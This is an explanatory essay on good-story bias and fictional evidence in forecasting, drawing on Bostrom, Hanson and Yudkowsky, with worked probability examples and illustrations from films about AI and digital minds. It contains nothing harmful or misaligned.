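# Good-story bias and fictional evidence in forecasts of the future, including forecasts about digital minds

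## Why stories matter to forecasts of the future

Good-story bias is a proposed tendency to overestimate the probability of futures that would make good stories, because novels, films and television have made those futures familiar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the bias in 2001, and other writers have since argued over how far fiction misleads forecasters and whether it can also help them. The question matters because most people encounter ideas about the far future in fiction. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, the economist Robin Hanson remarked that most discussion of anything beyond the near future takes place in science fiction, because academics rarely discuss it for fear of being associated with the many wishful thinkers it attracts.

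Suppose you ask someone whether people would enslave copied minds, meaning minds that run on computers and that an owner can duplicate like files. They have never met a copied mind, but they immediately remember a film in which a company copies a woman and makes the copy work without pay, so they answer that this would probably happen. Although a screenwriter invented the story, the answer feels learned from experience because most of what people recall that easily did happen somewhere.

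The answer may still be right. People have enslaved one another through much of recorded history, and a reader who argued from that record would be arguing from evidence. The dispute is over what, if anything, the film adds to that evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) describes the same habit in conversations about artificial intelligence. When he asked people to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone they might use about a historical event.

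### Credence, availability and the conjunction rule

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. It depends on what the person knows, so someone can reasonably give some credence to an event that is physically impossible. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a survey of threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its potential, gives the example of the first atomic bomb. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but given what anyone knew at the time, the worry deserved a credence above zero.

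No society of digital minds has existed yet, so forecasts about such societies can't rest on counts of past cases and can only be credences. When people lack a count, they often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call availability. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) illustrates it with a question: do more English words begin with R, or have R as their third letter? Most people wrongly say that more begin with R, because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park". The shortcut works well enough when common things are also easy to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency determines what people remember, such as the success of a film.

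Under the conjunction rule of probability, two things together can never be more probable than either alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). For example, the probability that people will copy minds and enslave the copies can't be higher than the probability that people will copy minds. So each detail that an author adds to a scenario, meaning a description of one possible course of events, lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. If a scenario has five details, far fewer than a film plot has, and each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

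The rule applies to comforting scenarios as much as to frightening ones. Yudkowsky imagines someone who says we needn't fear a war fought with nanotechnology (machinery built to atomic precision), because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, stop it from spreading until a defensive shield exists, and keep this up indefinitely. This reassurance is also a story, and it is wrong if any one of its parts is wrong.

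Availability and the conjunction rule together explain why fiction is an unreliable guide to the future. The details that make a plot vivid, and so easy to recall, also make the whole plot less probable. The forecast "people may treat some digital minds badly, in ways that are hard to foresee" is much more likely to be right than a film's detailed story of such mistreatment, but it is also less memorable.

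### Digital minds and brain emulation

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. This definition leaves open whether such a mind would be conscious or would only behave like a thinking being. The answer matters a lot for whether anyone could wrong it, but less for what work it could do or how many such minds there might be.

A brain emulation, or em, is a digital mind that engineers would make by scanning a particular human brain and running a model of it. "Upload" means the same thing in most fiction. In his 1994 article "If Uploads Come First", Hanson starts by supposing that people learn to model small units of the brain before they learn to build human-level artificial intelligence by other means. In that case, an engineer who can model the small units and has a scan of how they connect could run a whole person without understanding how the person thinks. The resulting mind would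 start out with that person's memories, skills and wants.

Three properties set digital minds apart from human ones, and forecasts about them turn largely on these.

- They can be copied. Raising and training a human worker takes around two decades, while duplicating a digital one would take only the hardware and the time needed to copy the data. Hanson expected uploads to multiply quickly for this reason and wages to fall, though he also expected total wealth to rise.
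- They can run at different speeds. The same program finishes sooner on a faster computer, so a mind running at a hundred times human speed would live through a year in less than four days. An owner could also run it slowly to save money.
- They can be switched off. Whoever controls the hardware can stop the program, and can start it again later if a saved copy exists. Bostrom raises this possibility about human beings themselves: if we are in fact computer-emulated minds living in a simulation, then someone might shut the simulation down at any time, and he counts this among the ways humanity could end.

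Human life has only loose parallels to copying or pausing a digital mind. Twins share genes but not memories, and a sleeper doesn't need anyone's permission to wake up. Forecasters can learn from the history of slavery how owners treat people they can buy and sell, but not how they would treat workers they could duplicate overnight or pause between tasks. Readers have little except stories on which to base their intuitions about those points.

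### Three claims about fiction

Critics of fiction as a guide to the future make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that stories are a biased sample of possible futures. The second is that stories are no evidence at all about the future. The third is that stories distort people's judgement even when they know the stories are fictional.

In "Technology Fiction", an article in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990), the physicist and novelist John Cramer argued that "basic incompatibilities between good story telling and accurate prophecy" make fiction a biased sample of possible futures. A story needs conflict and suspense, and a technology that can do almost anything spoils both. The setting has to resemble the present enough for readers to follow it. The cast has to be small, although real technological revolutions involve thousands of important people.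 Writers also cannot easily portray characters much more intelligent than themselves.

Cramer then surveyed the nanotechnology novels of the time, and his examples show these pressures. In *Copernick's Rebellion*, Leo Frankowski put a revolution in genetic engineering in the hands of two clever and lucky men. Jeffrey Carver made nanotechnology the secret of a single faction, so the rest of his civilisation stayed much as it was. Vernor Vinge expected technology to accelerate until it transformed everything, but in *Marooned in Realtime* his characters sleep through the transformation and wake up on an empty Earth, so he didn't have to describe it. Cramer thought a real nanotechnology revolution would involve armies of scientists and engineers working on many fronts, and would probably not make a good story. He picked the dozen or so works in his survey himself, so it can't measure how large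 the skew is, but it does make the direction plausible. Forecasters who know the direction of a skew can try to correct for it, much as a pollster who has reached too few young people gives extra weight to the ones who answered.

A stronger claim is that stories are not evidence at all, which would leave no bias to correct. Even a lopsided poll records real people's answers, whereas a film about enslaved copies records no actual case. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Borg, the cold, half-mechanical villains of *Star Trek*. A viewer who concludes from them that linking brains to computers makes people unfeeling has generalised from cases that never occurred. Yudkowsky makes one exception, for the author's decision to write a character in a certain way. That decision is a real event, and it can be given as much weight as the author's judgement deserves, after allowing for other reasons the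 author may have had.

That exception makes the two claims closer than they look. If fifty well-informed novelists all imagine that owners will mistreat copied minds, they have invented the mistreatment, but they have also expressed fifty real opinions. The term "biased sample" makes most sense when applied to these opinions. They are a sample of what writers thought was both possible and worth a reader's time, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much each consideration mattered.

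The psychological claim, that stories sway people's estimates, is independent of the claims that films are slanted and that they contain no evidence. Someone could accept both of those claims and then easily disregard films. A collection of stories that matched the true odds could also still push a reader too far towards whichever one the reader saw last. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that films are not so easy to disregard. Experimenters had found that people's estimates drift towards a number even when they know it is irrelevant, and he asked how much more a whole book or television series might sway them. This extrapolates from numbers to stories, which are very different, and only experiments with stories can show whether it holds.

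Definitions often blend two claims, that fiction is no evidence and that it is a biased sample. LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, defines generalization from fictional evidence as drawing real-world conclusions from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". The word "invented" supports the first claim, and "selected" supports the second. A summary from the site's wiki, reposted by MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, calls fiction an unrepresentative data set, which treats it as data.

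Good-story bias in Bostrom's sense requires both that stories are skewed and that people's sense of what is realistic follows the stories they take in. Bostrom supposed the second but did not claim to have shown it. The Alignment Forum's entry *Good-Story Bias* uses the term for shaping predictions so that they sound good as stories, a different mistake that even a forecaster who had never seen a film could make.

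### Origins and positions

Writers disagreed about how well science fiction predicts the future before the terms "good-story bias" and "generalization from fictional evidence" existed. In his 1986 foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that the most successful attempts to predict science and technology had come from science fiction writers such as Jules Verne and H. G. Wells. In a 1990 survey of the fiction that followed Drexler's book, Cramer judged that such writers had an unimpressive record as prophets. Bostrom circulated the first version of his paper in 2001 and published it in 2002. Yudkowsky coined "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk and used it in his 2006 chapter, where he cited good-story bias as a related idea. Hanson discussed the conflict between storytelling and forecasting in a blog post, "Biases of Science Fiction",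 which the index in LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* dates to 2 December 2006. Yudkowsky published an essay on generalization from fictional evidence on 16 October 2007. The argument has continued since then, and LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* lists Wei Dai's "Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight" from January 2010.

Bostrom suggests correcting for good-story bias by raising one's credences in dull futures and lowering them in dramatic ones. Hanson suspects a wider fiction bias, in which people's expectations about life in general differ from reality in the same ways that fiction does. Yudkowsky would rather not start from stories at all, because doing so lets a scriptwriter choose the question. Defenders of science fiction reply that exploring is different from predicting. Scientific American's *Shamans of Small* says the question "What if...?" is central to the genre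 and serious prediction is not. Hanson has also proposed keeping science fiction premises, such as uploads, but using professional economics instead of a plot to work out what would follow.

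## Correcting for what makes a good story: Bostrom and Hanson

Bostrom argues for good-story bias in a single paragraph of his 2002 paper. After listing the ways in which humanity might come to an end, he looks for indirect reasons to think that people's estimates of those risks are too high or too low. One such reason might be psychological. He asks readers to suppose that people get their sense of which futures are "plausible and realistic" from television, films and novels. His only support for this is the observation that much of what people hear about the future reaches them as entertainment.

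If the supposition is true, people will mistake familiar stories for realistic ones. Bostrom's example is humanity suddenly dying out, with no warning and no other civilisation to take its place. He thinks this may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off monsters or robot soldiers. But few people would pay to see a film about it, so studios rarely make one. Viewers who have watched the heroes win dozens of times may then come to think sudden extinction is too far-fetched to worry about.

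Credences in a complete set of outcomes have to add up to 100%, so when Bostrom's correction lowers credence in the dramatic outcomes, it must raise credence in the dull ones by the same amount. Bostrom expects this to make existential risks that are hard to turn into a plot seem more likely relative to the others. He doesn't say which risks these are, but one candidate from his own catalogue is what he calls a "whimper", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value, without a villain or a last stand to build a story around.

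He adds that the correction would "possibly" also raise the probability of existential disaster as a whole. He is right to hesitate, because the correction also raises the probability of boring futures, many of which contain no disaster. The total risk goes up only if stories show too few catastrophes overall. There is some reason to think they do. In a footnote elsewhere in the paper, he says that fiction seems to favour happy endings, with exceptions such as *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*.

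Similar reasoning can also lead to the opposite worry. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argued that people worry too much about Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, because it has the pull of a charismatic leader. They drew on psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry, so worrying about Skynet leaves less worry for an uncharismatic threat such as climate change. In their account, good reasons for worrying more come from new evidence about the threat, whereas a new film with attractive actors changes how much people worry without providing such evidence.

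Both arguments could be correct, since filmmakers neglect silent extinctions like the one in Bostrom's example and favor loud ones like Skynet's. But Agar and Vilaça openly decline to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without that estimate, they can show that some of the fear comes from films but not that the fear is excessive, because a threat that makes a good film may also be real.

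### How good the psychological evidence was

Bostrom described the data on how people estimate risks as ambiguous. Some of the studies he cites suggest that people are too optimistic about themselves. About three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver. In one survey, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field, and in another, 94% thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Most people also think common misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to other people.

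Other research reached different conclusions. Many researchers believe that the public overestimates heavily publicised dangers such as plane crashes and murders, which fits good-story bias quite well. One study found that people overestimated a wide range of everyday risks to their own health, while another found the available data consistent with the public estimating risks rationally. As Bostrom describes it, none of this research concerned novels or films. He also warned that applying even firm evidence about personal risks to human extinction would require care.

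He also suggested in a footnote that the findings might conflict because people may adjust for a bias once they hear about it, which changes the bias that researchers are trying to measure. Someone who already dismisses killer robots as "just science fiction" has discounted them once, perhaps by too much, and applying his correction as well would make the estimate worse.

Later in the paper, Bostrom says that putting the probability of existential disaster below 25% would be misguided. He bases that figure on the balance of all his evidence and does not say how much, if at all, good-story bias contributed to it.

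### Hanson's wider rule

If Hanson is right that fiction biases what people expect of life in general, a simple way to correct many mistakes at once is to find out how fiction tends to differ from reality and move estimates in the other direction. He tried this on comedies about teenagers, which tend to portray parents and teachers as clueless and sexually repressed but ready to help when asked. He suggested that teenagers should conclude that the adults around them know more than they seem to, have better sex lives and are less available to help.

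Bostrom's correction changes the probability of a whole future, while Hanson's can also change parts of one, such as how many people take part in it or how much depends on luck. To use Hanson's correction, a forecaster needs a list of the ways in which fiction departs from reality. For science fiction, Hanson used Cramer's 1990 essay. A forecaster who reverses the constraints on writers that Cramer described would expect less open conflict than in the novels, more powerful technology, a stranger world, far more people influencing events, and possibly minds that no novelist could portray.

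Cramer's evidence that the constraints spoil predictions is mixed. In his essay for the Foresight Institute, he pointed out that no global nuclear war had happened, although stories set after one were hugely popular. He also knew of no science fiction that had accurately predicted AIDS, junk bonds or the collapse of the iron curtain. Hardly anyone else had predicted those either, so the misses may be weak evidence about storytelling. The absence of a nuclear war doesn't prove much either, because an event can be quite likely and still not happen. Bostrom's paper repeats a report that President Kennedy once put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even.

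In *Biases Of Fiction*, Hanson drew a longer list from advice to novelists. He summarised an essay on common writing mistakes by a man who had taught professional writing at the University of Oklahoma for more than twenty years. One of the teacher's students, Wally, wrote flat characters. When Wally protested that he had taken them all from real life, the teacher replied that this was the problem, because real people are dull on the page and a writer has to exaggerate them enormously.

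Hanson used this advice to identify several ways fiction differs from life. Characters have simpler and clearer motives than real people, and their actions follow more closely from those motives. They are more likely to fight for what they want, particularly when someone resists them, and they quarrel openly more often. They mostly talk in pairs, briefly and to the point. Outcomes depend on their plans, while outcomes in life depend much more on chance and large social forces. Hanson added his own observation that good deeds are rewarded more often in stories than in life, and that good characters have more of the other virtues than good people do.

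Big organisations are scarce in fiction too. In *Why We Fight Over Fiction*, Hanson suggested that readers find it hard to judge right and wrong inside large firms, government agencies and markets, so authors avoid them. The exceptions are cases with an obvious culprit, such as a company whose pollution causes cancer. A novel about copied minds is therefore likely to give them one cruel owner. Under Hanson's rule, a forecaster would pay more attention to companies, regulators and the price of computer hardware.

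The writing teacher also explained some of these habits by saying that readers know a story is made up, so it has to be more logical than life before they will believe it. They won't believe a lucky coincidence that saves the hero, though such coincidences happen all the time. So what an audience finds believable differs from what is common, and it may have differed before anyone wrote a novel. Fiction could be reflecting people's biases instead of causing them. If so, Hanson's rule would still work, since a forecaster could still use fiction to find the biases, but Bostrom's supposition about where they come from would be partly wrong.

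Hanson's list describes one kind of commercial storytelling, and other novels may differ from it. Cowen (2005), in *Is a Novel a Model?*, wrote that most characters in novels have complex motives and behave oddly. Madame Bovary wants nearly every man except the husband who adores her, and Captain Ahab wrecks his life to take revenge on a whale. Cowen was comparing fictional characters with the tidy, calculating people in economists' models, while Hanson was comparing them with real people, so their claims can both be true. Fictional characters may well fall between the two. If so, an economist who corrects for fiction should expect real people to be messier than novels suggest, and much messier than economists' models suggest.

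### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what the correction involves. Suppose that only three futures are possible: a quiet extinction, with a true probability of 10%; a war that human heroes win, with 2%; and an undramatic outcome, with 88%. Suppose also that writers are more willing to tell some of these stories than others, so that the futures' relative chances of becoming a story, or weights, are 1 for the heroic war, 0.05 for the undramatic outcome and 0.01 for the quiet extinction.

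Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.001 for the quiet extinction, 0.02 for the war and 0.044 for the undramatic outcome, which add up to 0.065. Dividing each product by that total gives each outcome's share of the stories audiences see.

| Future | True probability | Weight | Share of stories | Corrected, with the war's weight wrongly set at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet extinction | 10% | 0.01 | 1.5% | 8.5% |
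| Heroic war | 2% | 1 | 31% | 17% |
| Undramatic outcome | 88% | 0.05 | 68% | 75% |

Someone who took the stories as a fair sample would think the war about fifteen times as likely as it is and would almost ignore the extinction. Dividing each share by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 100% corrects the error. If *s* is a future's share of stories and *w* is its weight, its true probability is *s*/*w* divided by the sum of *s*/*w* over all the futures. With the right weights, this gives exactly 10%, 2% and 88%.

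The last column shows the estimates if the forecaster guesses 0.1 for the war's weight instead of 1. The estimate for the war is then 17%, more than eight times too high. That is still closer to the truth than 31%, and the estimate for the quiet extinction is nearly right. A guess of 10 would put the war at about 0.2%, ten times too low.

In this example the correction raises the probability of extinction, as Bostrom thought it might. A different weight would reverse that. Suppose the 10% stood for a spectacular extinction, which writers like twenty times as much as the quiet one, giving it a weight of 0.2. It would then fill about 24% of stories, and the correction would lower the estimate to 10%, as Agar and Vilaça would expect. Whether the correction should make people more or less afraid depends on the weights, which neither Bostrom nor Agar and Vilaça measured.

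### Finding the weights

Weights are easy to measure when someone has counted the real events. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared US deaths from fifteen causes with how often three news organisations mentioned those causes in 2023. Heart disease caused 29% of these deaths but got 2.8% of the coverage in the *New York Times*. Homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was more than 18,000. By these figures, a homicide received over 400 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease. Fox News and the *Washington Post* were similarly skewed, so switching to either would not have corrected the bias.

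But the researchers could calculate those weights only because they already had the death statistics, and anyone who has the statistics doesn't need to correct the newspapers. No such statistics exist for the future, so a forecaster has to borrow weights from elsewhere and hope they apply.

Medical dramas offer a way to test that hope, because hospitals record how many patients survive when their hearts stop. In *Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in "The Pitt"*, Kulyk, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) compared the results of six studies of television drama with real registries. In episodes of *Grey's Anatomy* and *House*, where nearly all the cases happened in hospital, half of the patients survived to go home, compared with 22% in American hospitals. That difference would result if writers were about three and a half times as likely to pick a patient who survived as one who died. *Cardiopulmonary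 resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows* reports survival in hospital of 43.3% on screen and 17.4% in reality, which gives a similar weight of about 3.6.

The same weight can be tested on *The Pitt*, a series it did not come from. Six of the thirteen patients whose fate viewers learn survived, or 46%. Dividing the odds of survival by three and a half lowers this to about 20%, close to the real figure. The correction fails for *ER*. In one large sample of its episodes, only 5% of patients survived to leave hospital, already far below the real rate, and the correction would lower this to less than 2%. The 5% may be so low partly because the series often didn't show what happened to its patients. *Star Trek* was also grimmer than reality. Only 12% of its patients given resuscitation got their pulse back, compared with 71% in American hospitals.

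So a borrowed weight can work well for similar stories but shift estimates in the wrong direction for others, even within one narrow subject. The rule would still help many viewers. Bitter, Patel and Hinyard (2021), in *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas*, noted that in several studies laypeople put survival after resuscitation above 40 to 50%. Someone who lowered such an estimate because television exaggerates survival would end up closer to the truth, whether or not television had caused the belief.

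The best response to unknown weights is to claim less precision. A forecaster can try several plausible weights and see whether the conclusion holds for all of them. In the invented example, any weight for the war above 0.05 lowers the estimate below 31%, so the forecaster knows the direction of the correction but not its size. Advice to writers helps because it is evidence about the weights that doesn't require knowing the future. If a teacher tells students to avoid coincidences, coincidences are probably rarer in their stories than in reality.

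Cowen noted that no one reads more than a small fraction of published novels, and that people tend to choose ones that agree with their views. For example, a left-wing reader may prefer Upton Sinclair, and a libertarian may prefer Ayn Rand. Even a perfect set of weights for all fiction would therefore be wrong for a particular person, who would need to consider which novels they have read.

Hanson suggested two remedies that need no weights. In *Overcoming Fiction* he recommended apparently true stories, such as biographies, because people can check them. He also wanted versions of famous films that kept the events but reversed viewers' sympathies, so that E.T. would turn out to be a scout for an alien invasion. Such a film could show viewers how much of their judgement came from the storyteller's tricks. It would do little to improve a forecast, though, because it would keep the unlikely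 events.

### Dull futures are numerous, and some are impossible

Bostrom's advice to raise one's credence in boring hypotheses is hard to apply because there are so many of them. The undramatic outcome in the example has a probability of 88%, but it covers an enormous number of different futures, most of which must be very improbable. A forecaster who gave twenty dull scenarios an extra ten percentage points each would add 200 percentage points, although the probabilities of all possible futures must sum to 100%.

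Forecasters can avoid this by raising the probability of the whole group while keeping each member's probability small. In practice, that means reserving a large share of the probability for futures that nobody has described. Bostrom did something like this by including "something unforeseen" in his catalogue of risks, since he thought it foolish to be confident that anyone had already imagined every serious danger. Agar and Vilaça want to add more specific threats to the list. They compare the task to that of a travel insurer, who has to consider lost luggage and bad weather as well as kidnapping before setting a price, and they want people from many cultures to contribute threats that Hollywood has ignored. A longer list makes people less likely to overlook a dull danger, but they still need a way to divide the probability among the entries.

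Some people use a rule of thumb to correct for how dull a prediction is, which can go wrong in another way. In a talk transcribed as *Tyler Cowen on Stories*, Cowen advised listeners to be suspicious of anything that would make a great film. He thought stories focus more on plots and intentions than on accidents, and recommended asking which stories no one has an incentive to tell. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* similarly suggests being a little more sceptical of a prediction if the answer to all three of these questions is yes: Could it be the plot of a successful book or film? Would people feel they were living in interesting times if it came true? Is it supposed to happen within the next three or four decades?

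The essay's main example is the 2011 film *Contagion*, in which a virus kills a quarter or more of the people it infects, within 48 hours. The pandemic that arrived nine years later was much slower and killed a far smaller proportion. A correct prediction could also have got three yeses, though the film seems to support the test. An example is a prediction in 2011 that within ten years a new virus would close schools around the world and kill millions of people. The film was wrong in its details, which the conjunction rule would have given reason to doubt without any reference to films.

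Dullness is not evidence that something will happen. A future may be missing from fiction because it would bore an audience or because it is so unlikely that no one thought of it, and a forecaster can't tell which from its absence alone. The arithmetic has the same limit, since dividing a share of zero by even a tiny weight still gives zero. The correction makes sense only for the part of a credence that came from stories. If someone estimates the risk of an asteroid strike from crater counts, the number of asteroid films is irrelevant, and lowering the estimate because of them would mean ignoring good evidence.

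Hanson's readers also pointed out that people sometimes copy fiction. People who imitate a favourite hero make life a little more like the story, so a forecaster who corrects fully for fiction's influence will overcorrect. The correction should be smaller for forecasts of what people will try to build or how they will behave in a crisis, since imitation could affect these, but imitation can hardly affect a quiet extinction caused by something no one saw coming.

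All of these corrections also assume that the stories began as a fair sample of real events, from which editors picked the exciting ones. That assumption holds for newspapers but not for novels, which contain only their authors' opinions. Dividing by weights can at most recover what novelists believed before they made it exciting, and they may have believed it because of earlier novels. Yudkowsky concluded that correcting a forecast that began with a story is not enough.

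## Refusing to start from stories: Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Yudkowsky thinks that novels would not be analyses of the future even if they were free of every distortion that Bostrom and Hanson describe. Such novels would contain quiet extinctions as often as the true odds require, their characters would have muddled motives, and luck would matter as much as it does in life. But *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* argues that "stories don't use probability distributions". A probability distribution lists the things that might happen and gives each one a probability. Analysts can offer one, or say "I don't know" when they know too little, but a novelist has to pick one course of events and fill in details such as the colour of a character's earrings.

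Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody story that gives probabilities instead of fixed details. Bob Merkelthud creeps into an alien spacecraft with the only weapon that works against the Space Monsters. There is a 30% chance that the weapon is a titanium sword, a 20% chance that it is an iron crowbar, and a 45% chance that it is a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge. The remaining 5% covers possibilities too minor to list. There is also a significant chance that Susan Wifflefoofer is there instead of Bob. The weapon probabilities add up to 100%, but nobody could enjoy a whole novel written this way. Mark Twain came close to an exception in "A Medieval Romance", which he ended by telling readers that he couldn't see how to get his heroine out of trouble, but he had still committed himself to everything before the last page.

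Many stories together might form a distribution, even though a single story can't. A reader of the essay brought up computer programs for the board game Go, which judged a position by playing many random games from it to the end and counting the wins. The count is informative even though each game, like a novel, follows a single line of events. The programs could generate these games because they had the rules of Go, but nobody has comparable rules for generating futures.

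Yudkowsky told another reader that his complaint was not about how authors choose events. An author who thinks the stock market has a 60% chance of rising might roll a ten-sided die, get a seven and write that the market fell. The reader learns that the market fell, but not how likely that was. To estimate the odds, readers of the perfect publisher would have to tally events across many novels. After a hundred novels, their estimate of a 10% risk would typically be off by about three percentage points, and they would have a 90% chance of never having read about a future whose true probability was one in a thousand.

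### Ten details under one title

People refer to a famous story by its title, which hides how much the story contains. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is asking whether machines will defeat humanity, keep the survivors alive, store them in capsules and feed them a shared simulated world, among other things. Yudkowsky thinks the short label makes these separate events look like a single one.

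Suppose a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the story as a whole is probably false even though each detail is likely to be true. If each detail had a 95% chance of being true, the whole story would have about a 60% chance, and at 50% each it would have about one chance in a thousand.

The 11% figure assumes that the ten details are independent. If they all had a single cause, so that they were either all true or all false, the whole story would be 80% likely. Most scenarios fall somewhere in between. Machines that had already defeated humanity would find it easier to put people in capsules, but nothing in the plot makes one colour of earrings more likely than another. So 11% illustrates how much less likely a story can be than each of its details, and isn't an estimate for any particular film.

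### Ninety-eight bits out of a hundred

Yudkowsky's larger objection is to what happens before anyone asks whether the story is true. He argues that when a question has a huge number of possible answers, finding the right one is much harder than checking it.

He measures the difficulty in bits. One bit of evidence is twice as likely to turn up if a claim is true as if it is false, so it doubles the claim's odds. Suppose someone in a city of a million people has sent an anonymous letter. Because 2²⁰ is about a million, around 18 bits of evidence will narrow the city down to a handful of suspects, and a few more will identify the sender. A detective who begins by asking whether the dentist on Elm Street sent it, with no reason to pick that dentist, has skipped nearly all the work of narrowing down the suspects.

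A 100-bit claim is so specific that its odds start at about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Each bit of evidence for it doubles those odds, so *b* bits multiply them by 2 to the power *b*.

| Bits of evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ | about 8 in 10³¹ |
| 50 | 1 to 2⁵⁰ | about 1 in a quadrillion |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 105 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

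With half the evidence needed for even odds, the claim is still so improbable that there is no reason to discuss it ahead of countless others. At 98 bits it becomes a live possibility, and seven more bits make it nearly certain. Over nine tenths of the evidence is therefore needed just to make the claim worth considering. Yudkowsky complains that people who ask whether AIs will put us into capsules treat the idea as a live possibility without having the 98 bits of evidence. They took the hypothesis from a film and skipped the work of asking what they can and can't predict, which questions matter, and what they may have failed to think of.

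Yudkowsky uses 100 bits as an illustration and doesn't derive it from the plot of *The Matrix*. The right figure depends on how much of the plot the speaker means. A detail with an 80% chance of being true adds only about a third of a bit, so the ten-detail story above needs about three bits, and a story would need around 310 such details to reach 100. Details with many equally good alternatives, such as the design of the capsules, add far more. Someone who mentions *The Matrix* may mean only that machines could end up with more power than people. That claim is broad, so it doesn't need much evidence to deserve a hearing. It therefore helps to ask what the speaker means, because the argument is strong against people who take over a plot but weak against people who use a title as shorthand for a general worry.

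### Letting a scriptwriter choose the question

A film can also do damage by setting the topic of discussion. Yudkowsky compares this to negotiation, where whoever sets the terms of a debate nearly controls its outcome. Neither side in a gun control debate would let the other introduce it as a "shooting freak" or a "victim disarmament advocate". He sees no reason to let Hollywood scriptwriters set the terms either, even if they never meant to.

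*The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies that win after a long war, so they ask who will win and who should. They don't think of a machine so much more intelligent than its opponents that no war takes place. People also neglect several topics that Yudkowsky considers more important, including how many kinds of mind "artificial intelligence" could cover and how much the future depends on initial conditions. Journalists have asked him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which he likens to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich.

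One reader answered the journalists' question with "No", which is a perfectly good answer and shows that a slanted question doesn't force anyone into a false belief. But the answer doesn't raise the questions the journalists left out. Similarly, if a film prompts someone to ask whether owners would be cruel to copied minds, even a careful answer will leave out how many copies anyone would make and who would pay for the hardware.

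### The Borg and Tunç Blumenthal

Yudkowsky also suggests how invented cases get into people's reasoning. A person who sees three zebras forms the category "zebra" and then expects any striped, horse-shaped animal to be fast and good to eat. This happens automatically, and it works because the three zebras were real. He thinks the same thing happens when a viewer sees three Borg on *Star Trek* and then expects anyone with a computer in their brain to resemble them. Yudkowsky calls this a racial stereotype based on "literally zero evidence". The viewer doesn't believe the Borg will ever exist, but on hearing about brain implants asks whether the future will contain Borg. A better question would be how anyone knows that computer-assisted telepathy makes people less nice.

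His best example is a mistake of his own. During a discussion of how far machines might increase intelligence, someone said that Vernor Vinge apparently didn't expect much from linking brains to computers, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most technologically advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, didn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that he was defending a claim about the real world by citing a fictional character's injury. He could have said that Vinge chose to depict Tunç as crippled, for reasons that might or might not reflect Vinge's own forecast. He made a similar slip in the first draft of the essay, where he wrote of people who defend their use of *The Matrix* as an "example". He left the word in to point out later that a film is not an example of anything that has happened.

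The story about Tunç is more persuasive than the one about the Borg because it records an actual error by someone who had been warning others against it for years. It is still a single anecdote, and the essay offers no experimental evidence for its conjecture about how categories form.

### Using other people's imaginations

Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of borrowing from fiction is that people stop imagining for themselves. He compares this to George Orwell's complaint that writers reach for clichés before they have decided what they mean. He also quotes Robert Pirsig on a student who couldn't write about the town of Bozeman because she was trying to remember things worth repeating. It hadn't occurred to her that she could look at the town and describe what she saw.

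Readers joked that Yudkowsky had warned against other people's imaginations by quoting two other people, one of them from a book that is partly fiction. The joke is partly fair, since the quotations do help. Another commenter argued more seriously that people who read no science fiction often assume the future will be the present with jetpacks and silver jumpsuits, because they know no other scenario. Without other authors' ideas, the commenter said, they tend to reinvent bad science fiction. If that is right, the harm comes mainly from knowing one story very well, and someone who knew a hundred incompatible stories would be less likely to mistake any of them for the future.

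### Whether it is a fallacy

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who accuses someone of a fallacy has the burden of proof. The same entry distinguishes formal fallacies, which fail because of their logical structure, from informal ones, which can fail because of their content.

Generalizing from fictional evidence is a mistake because it counts something that never occurred as a case. Yudkowsky called it a *logical* fallacy, but this would make it an informal one, since the argument's structure is not at fault. "The machines turned on people there, so they might do it here" has the same structure whether "there" is a film or a factory in Ohio, and with the factory it is ordinary learning from experience.

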